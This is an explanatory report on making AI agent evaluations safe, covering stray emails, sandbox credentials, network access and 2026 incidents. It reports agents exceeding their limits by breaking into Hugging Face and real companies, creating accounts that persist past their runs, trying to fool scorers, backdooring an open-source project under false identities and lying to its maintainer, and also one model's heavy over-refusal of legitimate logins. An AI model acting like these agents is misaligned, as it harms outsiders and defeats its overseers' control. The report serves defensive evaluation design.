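If the mail tool was a mock, someone on the team reads the log, finds the accusation, corrects the ledger and runs the test again. If it was real, an official has to assess the report and may ask the company for documents. The company pays lawyers to explain sales that never took place, and the finance director comes under suspicion at work. The team can send a retraction, but the regulator has good reason not to drop the complaint on that basis alone, since people also withdraw true complaints under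 pressure. The regulator invites tips from the public, as the Philadelphia police did through the website where an Anthropic model left its false homicide tip, but that invitation hardly covers software tests, and the company issued no invitation at all.

A live connection would add very little to the measurement. The regulator's answer would probably arrive days or weeks after the run ended, too late for the grader to use. To measure how often the agent makes unfounded accusations, the team can run the mock version hundreds of times, with and without the duplicate sales. The mock cannot show how an official would treat the report, but the team does not need to know that to correct the agent's behaviour.

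Shapira and colleagues also report the closest documented parallel. After the two-week period, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, told it that a man was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and instructed it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed all its contacts and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was already suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients were asking the researcher about the message.

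The accused man's name, Haman Harasha, is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the message probably damaged no real person's reputation. A person had ordered Ash to send it, whereas the agent in the invented case acts on its own conclusion. The experiment shows that an agent may broadcast a serious accusation without checking it, but not that agents readily come up with such accusations themselves.

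### Whether a few stray emails are an acceptable price

Some researchers may accept small external effects in order to learn how agents behave. Binksmith made a version of this argument after the email to Pike, estimating that the time wasted would be "pretty minimal". A recipient can delete a thank-you note in seconds. The experiment also showed that agents told to count only appreciated acts had counted sent messages instead, which is useful to know before companies deploy such agents. Sage has also made more than a year of the Village's transcripts available to researchers.

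Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* describes a program that Pike himself designed in the 1980s, which posted machine-generated text to an online discussion group. Many readers took it for a person, and they had not agreed to take part in an experiment either.

Each email is a small burden, but that does not settle who may impose it. Sage chose to spend around $10,000 a month on computing for the Village, while the recipients could object only after an email had arrived. Researchers can often ask for volunteers instead. Participation in *Agents of Chaos* was voluntary, and its agents still sent real email through a real provider. However, Ash's public post about the six researchers went beyond what they had accepted.

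One drawback of volunteers is that they expect to hear from an agent. Binksmith wrote that people reacted more negatively to the emails than his team had predicted, and a group of willing AI researchers would probably not have revealed this. But a team could preserve much of the surprise by asking people in advance whether they would accept occasional unannounced messages over several months.

The time taken from recipients also grows with the number of runs and projects. If each recipient of the 157 Christmas messages spent two minutes on it, one week of one experiment took more than five hours of other people's time, and a hundred such experiments would take more than 500. The burden may also fall repeatedly on the same people. On Christmas Eve, Claude Haiku emailed Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript. The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 was considering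 both men as its next recipients. Test messages also add to the email people already receive. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that AI has evidently written and personalised.

The objection is reasonable for effects that the testers pay for and can largely reverse, such as a modest cloud bill. It is much weaker for messages to strangers, because it depends on the stray messages being harmless. An agent can use the same tool to send a thank-you note or an accusation of fraud, and a team that accepts a few stray emails cannot choose in advance which ones the agent will send.

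## Credentials inside the sandbox

A working credential lets an agent bypass the limits of its tools. Developers still lack standard practices for protecting secrets, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

### How secrets get in

Many secrets enter the sandbox as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. A developer sets a key once, and the harness's tools and the agent's own commands can then read it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes this, along with keeping keys in local files, as part of the usual way of deploying agents. The paper objects that an agent with such a key can reveal it as well as use it.

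Credentials also commonly enter the sandbox in configuration files. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a fleet of healthcare agents found keys in start-up files, in the agents' working folders and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. Scripts cause the same problem when a developer, or a program that generates scripts, writes keys into them.

A container image is the saved file system from which each new sandbox starts. If a developer copies a key into the image and deletes it in a later build step, an earlier layer of the image may still contain it. Every sandbox built from the image and every downloaded copy of the image then contain the key too.

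When runs share a service account, they all log in with the same credential, so the team doesn't have to issue a new one for each run. But the service cannot distinguish between the runs, and the team cannot revoke one run's access without cutting off the others.

An agent can also receive secrets while it is working, for example in an email with a one-time password, and an attacker may try to make this happen. In HarnessRisk, a benchmark by Bai and colleagues, attacks on each of the three harnesses succeeded most often in cases about setting up the harness, where the agent handles connections, credentials and security settings.

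### The key in the office assistant's script

Suppose the team in the office-assistant example adds an upload tool. The tool accepts only PDF files, stores them in one folder and never makes them public, but the team forgets to remove the cloud key from the set-up script.

An agent that has read the script can bypass the tool and its rules and still publish the invoice, because the cloud provider checks only the key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classifies such keys as bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has them. The service cannot tell the intended agent from one an attacker has taken over.

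The agent can also copy the key into a program, a note or an email. When the run ends, the team deletes the sandbox, but the copy still works until somebody revokes the key.

An agent can leak the key without ever using it. If it displays the set-up script to find out how the machine works, the key goes into the transcript and the model's next prompt. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key then spreads into logs, stored memory, error reports and code that the model writes. These records are a poor place for a secret because teams keep many of them for months and search them often.

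*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) found the same mechanism in practice. The study examined 17,022 skills (add-ons that give agents new abilities) from a public marketplace. Debug logging, in which a program prints details to help its developer find errors, accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. In an ordinary program these details appear on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness sends them to the model. Anyone who obtained the leaked credentials could have used 89.6% of them immediately.

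Designers also cannot rely on the agent to protect a key. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents give credentials to unauthorized destinations. When the task told them to log in somewhere, the models leaked credentials in 19.9% to 76.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked them in 31.2% of these runs, but in only 1.8% when the task did not explicitly ask it to log in. However, it also refused 88.3% of legitimate requests there, so much of its apparent caution was a reluctance to log in at all.

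### What the account allows and what the task needs

In the office-assistant example, both credentials permit far more than the task requires.

| Credential | What it permits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail password | Reading, deleting and sending any message, to any address | Reading the supplier's messages and sending one reply |
| Cloud key | Reading, changing, deleting and sharing every file, and renting servers | Adding one file to one folder |

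The mail and cloud providers enforce the middle column, but they know nothing about the test, so the team has to enforce the last column itself. Newer credentials narrow the gap between the two columns but don't close it. For example, a token may carry the permission "email.send", but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a permission does not specify the recipient, the content or the task.

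In a related failure, which security researchers call the confused deputy, a program with broad authority acts on the instructions of someone who lacks that authority. An agent with the mail password risks this whenever it reads an email from a stranger. A hostile instruction in the email can lead the agent to use the team's authority for the stranger's purposes, and the mail provider will see a valid login.

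### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began with a shared service account. OpenAI's research agents worked in separate containers, and many had no direct internet access. They installed software through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a service that fetches packages from public registries and stores them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many of the agents' workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design.

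On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it could not reach. It tried to reach them through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database and deliberately left a note asking others to upload it if they found it. The next day, agents in other runs began to find such notes and added their own. The credential that let the agents install packages also let them store files that other agents could read, so they did this without exploiting any flaw.

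By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. On 26 June, agents in a cyber evaluation used a different flaw to gain administrator rights with the shared credential. One agent created an account that would exist after its run ended. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders linked it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

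The agents' activity made the package service unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it, OpenAI discovered the unauthorised account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

A second message board appeared on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI's changes had not prevented it because the minimal permissions needed to install a package also let agents leave messages. The agents had also regained internet access, and a previously unknown flaw in the package service soon made that access reliable.

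These agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which had no solution. They searched online for anything that might help and found other people's credentials. By 9 July they had the login for a stranger's account at a storage company, and they used the account until 13 July to store files and stolen data. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on that platform. It confirmed that the accounts could make changes and posted the tokens on the message board, where agents in other runs could find them.

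From 11 July, the agents combined exposed tokens with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. Its servers leaked some of the company's own credentials, which the agents also shared, and these gave them access to further systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one production worker, a server that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform.

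The agents ran mostly on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI had found a few more such accounts in other evaluations.

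METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but wanted to help the other agents.

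The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, also describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat, which fits either account. METR's account is well supported because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. If METR is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' reason to break in.

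METR had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long for three people to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse them. Its remit did not cover the extent of the security breach, so the figures for workers and repositories come from OpenAI.

### Revoking what the agents had taken

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. The same day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It later removed the package service from the agents' environment.

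By then, revoking individual tokens was no longer enough. On 13 July, agents had stolen the package service's signing key, which the service uses to certify its tokens. On 19 July, agents in another run found the key in files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. That day, agents also read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud credential store. A team that finds a stolen credential therefore has to work out which other credentials someone could have obtained or created with it, and replace those too.

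Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so some of the work of responding fell to people whose accounts the agents had never accessed.

### Tokens in public records

The 14 tokens were in a public dataset before any agent looked for them, and finding such credentials in public data is common. The security company GitGuardian, whose figures Kenney and colleagues cite, detected about 23.8 million secrets in changes to public GitHub projects during 2024. It found at least one secret in 4.61% of the 69.6 million repositories it scanned. A vendor's detector can mistake other text for a key, and a detected key may no longer work. But Kenney and colleagues also cite earlier academic research that found many secrets on GitHub remained valid long after they were published.

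Published evaluation transcripts can add to this supply. Filters that search for familiar key formats catch many plain copies, but they may miss a key if an agent prints half of it in one step and the rest in another. To test protection against such cases, *SlotGuard* (2026) planted 852 synthetic credentials in 200 agent sessions. Some were embedded in longer text, derived from other values or spread over several turns. The paper counts a key as leaked if a reader could reassemble it from the pieces the filter left.

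Analysing transcripts can also spread the secrets they contain. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the logs contained attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, so the credentials in the logs did not leave the company.

### METR's stolen key

Outsiders can steal a key from an agent's environment even if the model does nothing wrong. METR (2026) describes one such theft in March 2026. One of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server, which held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had put the server online behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login for several days.

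The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key. Over the next three weeks, somebody used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of model credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits, so METR did not lose that sum in cash.

METR's normal work helped to hide the theft. Its evaluations use large volumes of model output and often produce strange errors, so heavy use and odd errors did not look suspicious. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests the developer had rejected for exceeding a rate limit. The free credits had no built-in spending ceiling, and METR could not set a limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and made credentials expire sooner.

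METR kept access to unreleased models and confidential information behind separate barriers. This precaution did work, because this researcher's key gave access only to public models. The same mistake with a key with broader access could have exposed a developer's unreleased model.

### Keys that are fake, short-lived or narrow

The safest credential for a test is a synthetic one, which looks real but opens nothing outside the test. The agent can still finish its task if a mock service accepts the credential. Synthetic credentials can also help measure behaviour. If the designers leave a fake administrator key in a folder that the task does not require, the mock service's log will show whether the agent used it. Synthetic credentials do not work when the test needs a real service.

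For live services, the harness can obtain a token at the start of each run and revoke it at the end. Any copy left in a transcript then stops working when the run ends, and the team can cut off one agent without disturbing the rest. The token still works during the run, however, and the agents at Hugging Face gained administrator rights in less than a day. The team also has to check which other systems issue tokens. On 9 July, OpenAI's rebuilt package service issued some that were valid for a year.

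Narrow permissions limit the damage while a token is valid. In the office-assistant test, the team could create a cloud key that adds new files to one folder but cannot read, delete or share anything. An agent that found this key could not use it to publish the invoice. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. The 14 Hugging Face tokens show why: their accounts had write access, so the agents could use them to publish files. But a designer may not foresee everything a narrow permission allows. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee that its agents would use package installation to post messages.

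### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that holds the credential and adds it only to permitted requests. In the office-assistant test, it would work like this:

1. Before the run, the team stores the cloud key in the broker and sets its rules: this run may add PDF files to the invoice folder and do nothing else.
2. The agent prepares an upload that contains a placeholder, such as "invoice-storage", where the key would normally go.
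3. The broker identifies the run and checks the destination, the type of request, the folder and the size of the file.
4. If the request meets the rules, the broker replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request to the cloud provider. Otherwise, it refuses the request and records the attempt.
5. The broker passes the provider's reply to the agent, after removing any secrets from it.

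The agent can complete the task without ever seeing the key, so it cannot copy the key or leave it in the transcript.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) uses placeholders in this way and addresses a gap. A broker can check only the requests that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the service could avoid its rules. If only the broker has the key, the other route is of little use, because the service will reject a request without one. The team must therefore also remove the old key from the set-up script. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes going further by using keys that never leave a hardware device and requiring a person to approve individual actions.

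Kenney and colleagues tested a broker that their own company sells. In September 2026, they ran 16 checks from inside its sandbox. A request to GitHub succeeded, although the program that sent it held no key. They found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common storage places, and the broker did not attach one to requests for unrelated websites. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no working connection would also have passed the other checks. In a separate case, the broker put a key in the wrong part of a request and the service rejected the request, but nothing leaked.

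These results show that the basic mechanism works, but they provide little evidence that it would withstand a capable agent that spends hours looking for a weakness. The researchers ran a short, fixed list of checks and did not test several known ways of redirecting a request.

### Misuse of permitted requests

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the requests it permits. If the mail broker may send email to any address, it will use the password to send the office assistant's message even to the wrong clerk. The team can restrict recipients to its own second mailbox, but then it has to know the right recipients in advance. Exact rules also do little to check content. The broker can confirm that a file is a PDF and goes to the right folder, but not that it is the right invoice.

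Kenney and colleagues accept this limit. They rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. They estimate that a broker lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The small second reduction is more believable because they sell a broker.

A broker would probably have stopped some steps in the OpenAI incident. The agents gained administrator rights in June by starting from the shared credential, which a broker would have kept from them. A rule that allowed only package downloads might also have blocked the first notes, because the agents had to store files to leave those notes. But the rule would not necessarily have stopped the second message board, which needed only the permissions for installing packages. A broker also could not have protected the 14 Hugging Face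 tokens, because strangers had published them online. OpenAI could keep its agents from using those tokens only by controlling where the agents could send requests.

In METR's case, the agent would have had no key to reveal. The attacker could still have sent requests to the model through the server, but only until METR shut the server down. The broker could also have enforced a spending limit, which the key lacked.

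A broker also puts many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 that someone had accessed secrets that users had stored for applications on its platform. OpenAI's agents reached a similar store in July 2026. Giving each test its own broker, with only the keys that test needs, would leave an intruder with much less to take.

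## Open, filtered and indirect network access

A broker cannot protect passwords that strangers have left online, so testers also have to decide which outside machines the agent can contact. They can choose from four main settings.

| Setting | What it blocks | What work it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | All traffic between the sandbox and outside machines | Tasks whose files and programs are already in place | The agent lacks a program it needs, or a configuration error leaves a connection open |
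| Approved list | Traffic to any destination the testers have not named | Work with a few known websites and services | An approved destination accepts harmful requests as well as useful ones |
| Mirror or cache | Direct contact with outside services | Installing software and reading stored copies | The agent uses the intermediary to reach further, or the intermediary lacks a file |
| Open | Nothing | Anything a person could do online | Any unforeseen action can reach a stranger |

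An agent can work in a sandbox with no network access because the harness contacts the model's provider from outside the sandbox. In a security test, the sandbox can also connect to a simulated company network, as long as that network has no link to the outside. But the designers have to supply in advance everything the task requires. For FutureSim, a forecasting test built from old news, Goel and colleagues disabled web search and download commands and gave the agents a local archive of 7.36 million articles. Agents made from 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls per run. The team chose the archive over outside search services because it had found problems with those services' date filters that could have let agents read the answers.

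A closed network can fail without anyone noticing, as when a configuration error connected Irregular's test environment to the internet. Anthropic looked for such errors after the event by searching its transcripts for public addresses and other signs of internet access, then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Testers can also check before a run. A script in the sandbox tries to contact an outside machine, and the harness starts the agent only if the attempt fails.

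Under an approved list, or allowlist, the sandbox sends its requests through a gateway, which drops any request whose destination is not on the list. The list alone does not restrict what the agent sends to an approved destination. On an encrypted connection, the gateway can normally read the destination's name but not the page requested or the data sent, unless it decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again.

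A mirror is a copy of a public collection, usually of software packages, on the testers' own server. If the testers fill the mirror before the run, they can disconnect it from the internet during the run. When an agent requests a package that a cache lacks, the cache downloads it from the public registry, stores a copy and passes it to the agent. The testers therefore don't have to guess which packages agents will request, but the cache needs an internet connection during the run.

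On an open network, no technical control keeps the agent within scope, so the testers rely on its instructions and training and, if those fail, on the caution of the people it contacts.

### What an approved destination accepts

An approved list has one entry for a service, even if the service does many things. Agents in security tests often need a code host such as GitHub to download tools that developers publish there. Approving its address also lets agents reach the features that anyone with an account can use to upload files, comment on other people's work and propose changes to their software.

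Package registries also accept uploads. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on a public registry to solve a capture-the-flag challenge. Machines outside the test later downloaded and ran it. In that case the whole network was open by mistake, but a registry is also an obvious candidate for an approved list. Some registries receive uploads at a separate address, which testers can leave off the list, but an entry for the registry's whole domain would allow uploads.

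The office-assistant test has the same problem with its cloud storage. If the team approved only the storage provider and a package registry, the agent could no longer search the web for the supplier, so it would probably not find the clerk's address. But if the list entry covered the provider's whole storage service, the agent could still make the invoice public or copy it into a stranger's bucket.

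Testers might try to allow downloads and block uploads. To do this, the gateway has to decrypt the traffic and apply a separate rule to each service, because downloading often involves sending data too. For example, Git, the standard program for copying code projects, sends the server a list of the versions it already has before it receives new ones, so a gateway that blocked every request containing data would also block these downloads. Even a request that only fetches a page can leak information, because the agent can put data in the web address.

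Withholding credentials helps, since a code host normally rejects uploads from anyone without an account. The agent may be able to open an account, but it usually needs a working email address to do so, and an allowlist that leaves out mail services makes an address harder to get.

### How a permitted service becomes an indirect path

An indirect path runs through a permitted service that has wider network access than the sandbox. If the sandbox can contact a cache that can contact the internet, the agent may be able to reach the internet by making the cache do something its designers did not intend. Testers who check only the sandbox's own connections will miss this route.

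A package cache is especially exposed because it must accept requests from untrusted code while staying connected to the outside. When it works properly, it takes a package's name and version and downloads that package from one registry only. OpenAI's agents got past this limit by exploiting flaws in the company's package service.

Other services provide an indirect path to the internet even when they work as intended. A tool that fetches web pages on the agent's behalf will visit any address unless its designers restrict it. Many code hosts also run their users' programs for automated testing, usually on machines with internet access. An agent with an account on such a host could run code there with internet access that its own sandbox denies.

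Testers can limit what is reachable through an indirect path by giving the intermediary its own list of approved destinations. If a cache can contact only one public registry, an intruder can reach only that registry through it. A mirror that the testers have filled in advance and disconnected gives no access to the outside, but it will lack some packages.

An outside service can also link sandboxes that have no direct connection if one agent writes something there that another can read. This happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, when the network was open.

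### The UK AI Security Institute incident

UK AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated company network in which an agent has a task such as finding a protected piece of data. Claude Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the institute deliberately left the internet connection open and the cyber classifiers off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

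Most of them were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent was searching the internet for anything connected to the exercise. It found a GitHub project whose name happened to match a keyword from the range, and then a second developer whose email domain happened to match an entry in the agent's own network records.

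The agent was looking for an indirect path into the range. It planned to add its code to the project, wait for an automatic update to install the code on a machine in the range, and take over that machine. The plan could not have worked because the project had no connection to the range. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have compromised people who worked on the project or later downloaded the software.

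The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities. It then submitted a contribution that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. It also wrote to two maintainers under invented names and sent them files, some malicious and some meant to persuade them to accept the contribution. Elsewhere, it planted hidden instructions for the AI tools that many programmers use.

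SC Media reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the contribution contained malware. The agent publicly denied this and rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its independent verification. During the dispute, the agent tried three versions of the malicious code. The maintainer rejected and closed the contribution.

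Another member of the public suspected that some of the agent's code was malicious and ran it in an isolated environment. The code worked, but this precaution limited the consequences. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a diagram from the institute's technical report that shows the agent briefly had access to that environment. The institute says the most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

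According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent in a separate run publicly posted its own GitHub login details for other agents on the same test to use, and left instructions for working together. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials. The institute had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they could all read the same public website.

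Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The agent registered accounts with six outside service providers and used such services to make attack tools in its sandbox reachable from the internet. It aimed the tools at a machine in the range, but the attack failed because of a technical error. Mythos 5 agents exposed tools in a similar way in four runs.

The totals of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerate the number of separate events, because one agent's campaign accounts for most of the actions. A fairer measure is the number of runs with unsanctioned action, which was nine of 43 for Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. Even these figures do not allow a proper comparison because, as The Hacker News points out, the institute did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs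 were also not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

### What the institute's monitoring caught

No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. On the institute's three axes, host isolation was strong and held throughout, but network isolation was deliberately omitted.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious contribution on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped all runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

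The response was fast, but the first unsanctioned actions had taken place more than two days earlier. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. The general monitoring raised an alert because one agent chose a route that stands out on almost any organisation's network. It might not have detected the same messages over an ordinary connection.

People outside the institute stopped the attack on the project. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub later suspended the account the agent had created, helped remove what the agents had left and notified the affected users.

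In August, the institute announced plans to work with METR on an independent review. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic published further analyses. Anthropic repeatedly restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original transcript, and the model began the attack on GitHub in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays under similar conditions, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Each replay began after the agent had already failed to solve the task by other means, so the 83% does not mean that most fresh runs would end in an attack.

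The institute repeatedly edited the summary of the agent's progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The agent therefore probably would not have stopped during the July run even if it had learned the truth. The October findings are detailed, but one analysis comes from the organisation that ran the test and the other from the company that built the model, so they do not replace an outside review.

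### Whether the institute should have expected it

The institute had opened the network to give agents tools and make the evaluations realistic. It considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A misconfigured prompt in some runs also led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. The institute does not think this fully explains their behaviour, because some agents attacked outsiders even when the prompt was correct.

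Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This is close to Willison's view that the attacks were unsurprising.

This description of the models is too simple. The institute had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, but nobody had told them to deceive volunteers. It found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's replays suggest that Mythos 5 was much more likely to attack than some other models, so experience with other models would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought the institute should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

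Willison's criticism applies much more strongly to the decision to leave the network open. The test had 122 runs, and expecting an attack in even one of them would have been reason enough to restrict access. The institute also had recent warnings. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions in the institute's test, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face and UK AISI published its own finding of cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is less serious than attacking a stranger, but in both cases an agent pursues its goal by means the testers had not intended.

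The institute's confidence that earlier agents had stayed within scope also rested on incomplete evidence, because it had no monitoring designed to catch out-of-scope actions as they happened. After the incident, it began searching old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, and iTnews reported that it had scanned about 40,000 of them.

Neither of the institute's reasons required a fully open network. Agents can get common tools from a mirror or a cache. The comparison with a human attacker is a better argument. Real attackers deceive software maintainers, so a test that prevents this may underestimate what a model could achieve. But the target in July was simulated, and no real maintainer could have helped an agent reach it. The institute learned a great deal from the attacks on outsiders about how Mythos 5 behaves, but almost nothing about whether it could solve the range.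 The designers could have tested deception as a means of attack by putting simulated maintainers inside the range.

The institute could also have used the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access and could resume most of its evaluations. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute has decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

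Other testers may still need some live access. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros* describes a graded approach by the writer Ava Callegari. Testers would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to approved destinations and decoy data. They would connect agents to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations. The institute similarly now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Under that rule, the need to download tools would have justified a mirror in July, but not a connection to GitHub's users.

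## What agents are told about the test, and what they believe

Testers must decide how open to make the network and what to tell the agent about it. The prompt's description of the environment, what the environment permits and what the agent believes can all differ. In the office-assistant test, the team might write in the prompt that the machine has no internet access, then leave the network open by mistake. An agent that finds a real company's website has to decide whether the prompt is wrong or the website is part of the test. If it decides that the website is simulated, it may also treat the clerk who works at the company as simulated.

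Testers can read the prompt and check the network, but they have to infer what an agent believes about the test. They can draw on its written reasoning, its answers when interrupted with a question, and how its behaviour changes when they alter the evidence it sees. These sources sometimes disagree, and the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the agent.

A configuration error can make the statement "You do not have internet access" in a prompt false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network turns out to be open. Anthropic, which gives both examples, now asks its outside testers to write boundaries as instructions. The prompts in its own incidents contained a false claim and set no boundary.

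### Anthropic's incidents

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company reviewed. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

All six runs were capture-the-flag tests in environments built by Irregular. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

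In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It noted in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but it broke in, took user data and deleted an account. The company being real did not make the model stop in any of the four runs.

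Claude Mythos 5 tried to get into another fictional company by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and waiting for the company to install it. Early on, it wrote that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, then convinced itself again that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

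The agent spent most of the run trying to get an account on the registry. It looked for a phone number, tried to obtain money to pay for one, and eventually found a way to register without one. The package stayed online for less than an hour, during which 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked a credential, which the agent used to enter that company's database. The agent mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise and was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

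An unreleased research model lost its target partway through a test, when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a sealed replica. It assumed that machines near its old target belonged to other competitors, and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

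In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then broke into an outside organisation's machine.

| Model | Runs | What happened to the intended target | How the agent described the real systems | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | 1 | The agent cut it off by accident | Part of the exercise | The agent used up its token budget |
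| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It stayed online, but the agent found no flag | Real, but part of the exercise | The agent lost access (in the run studied most closely) |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | The agent waited for it to install the package | Simulated | The session timed out |
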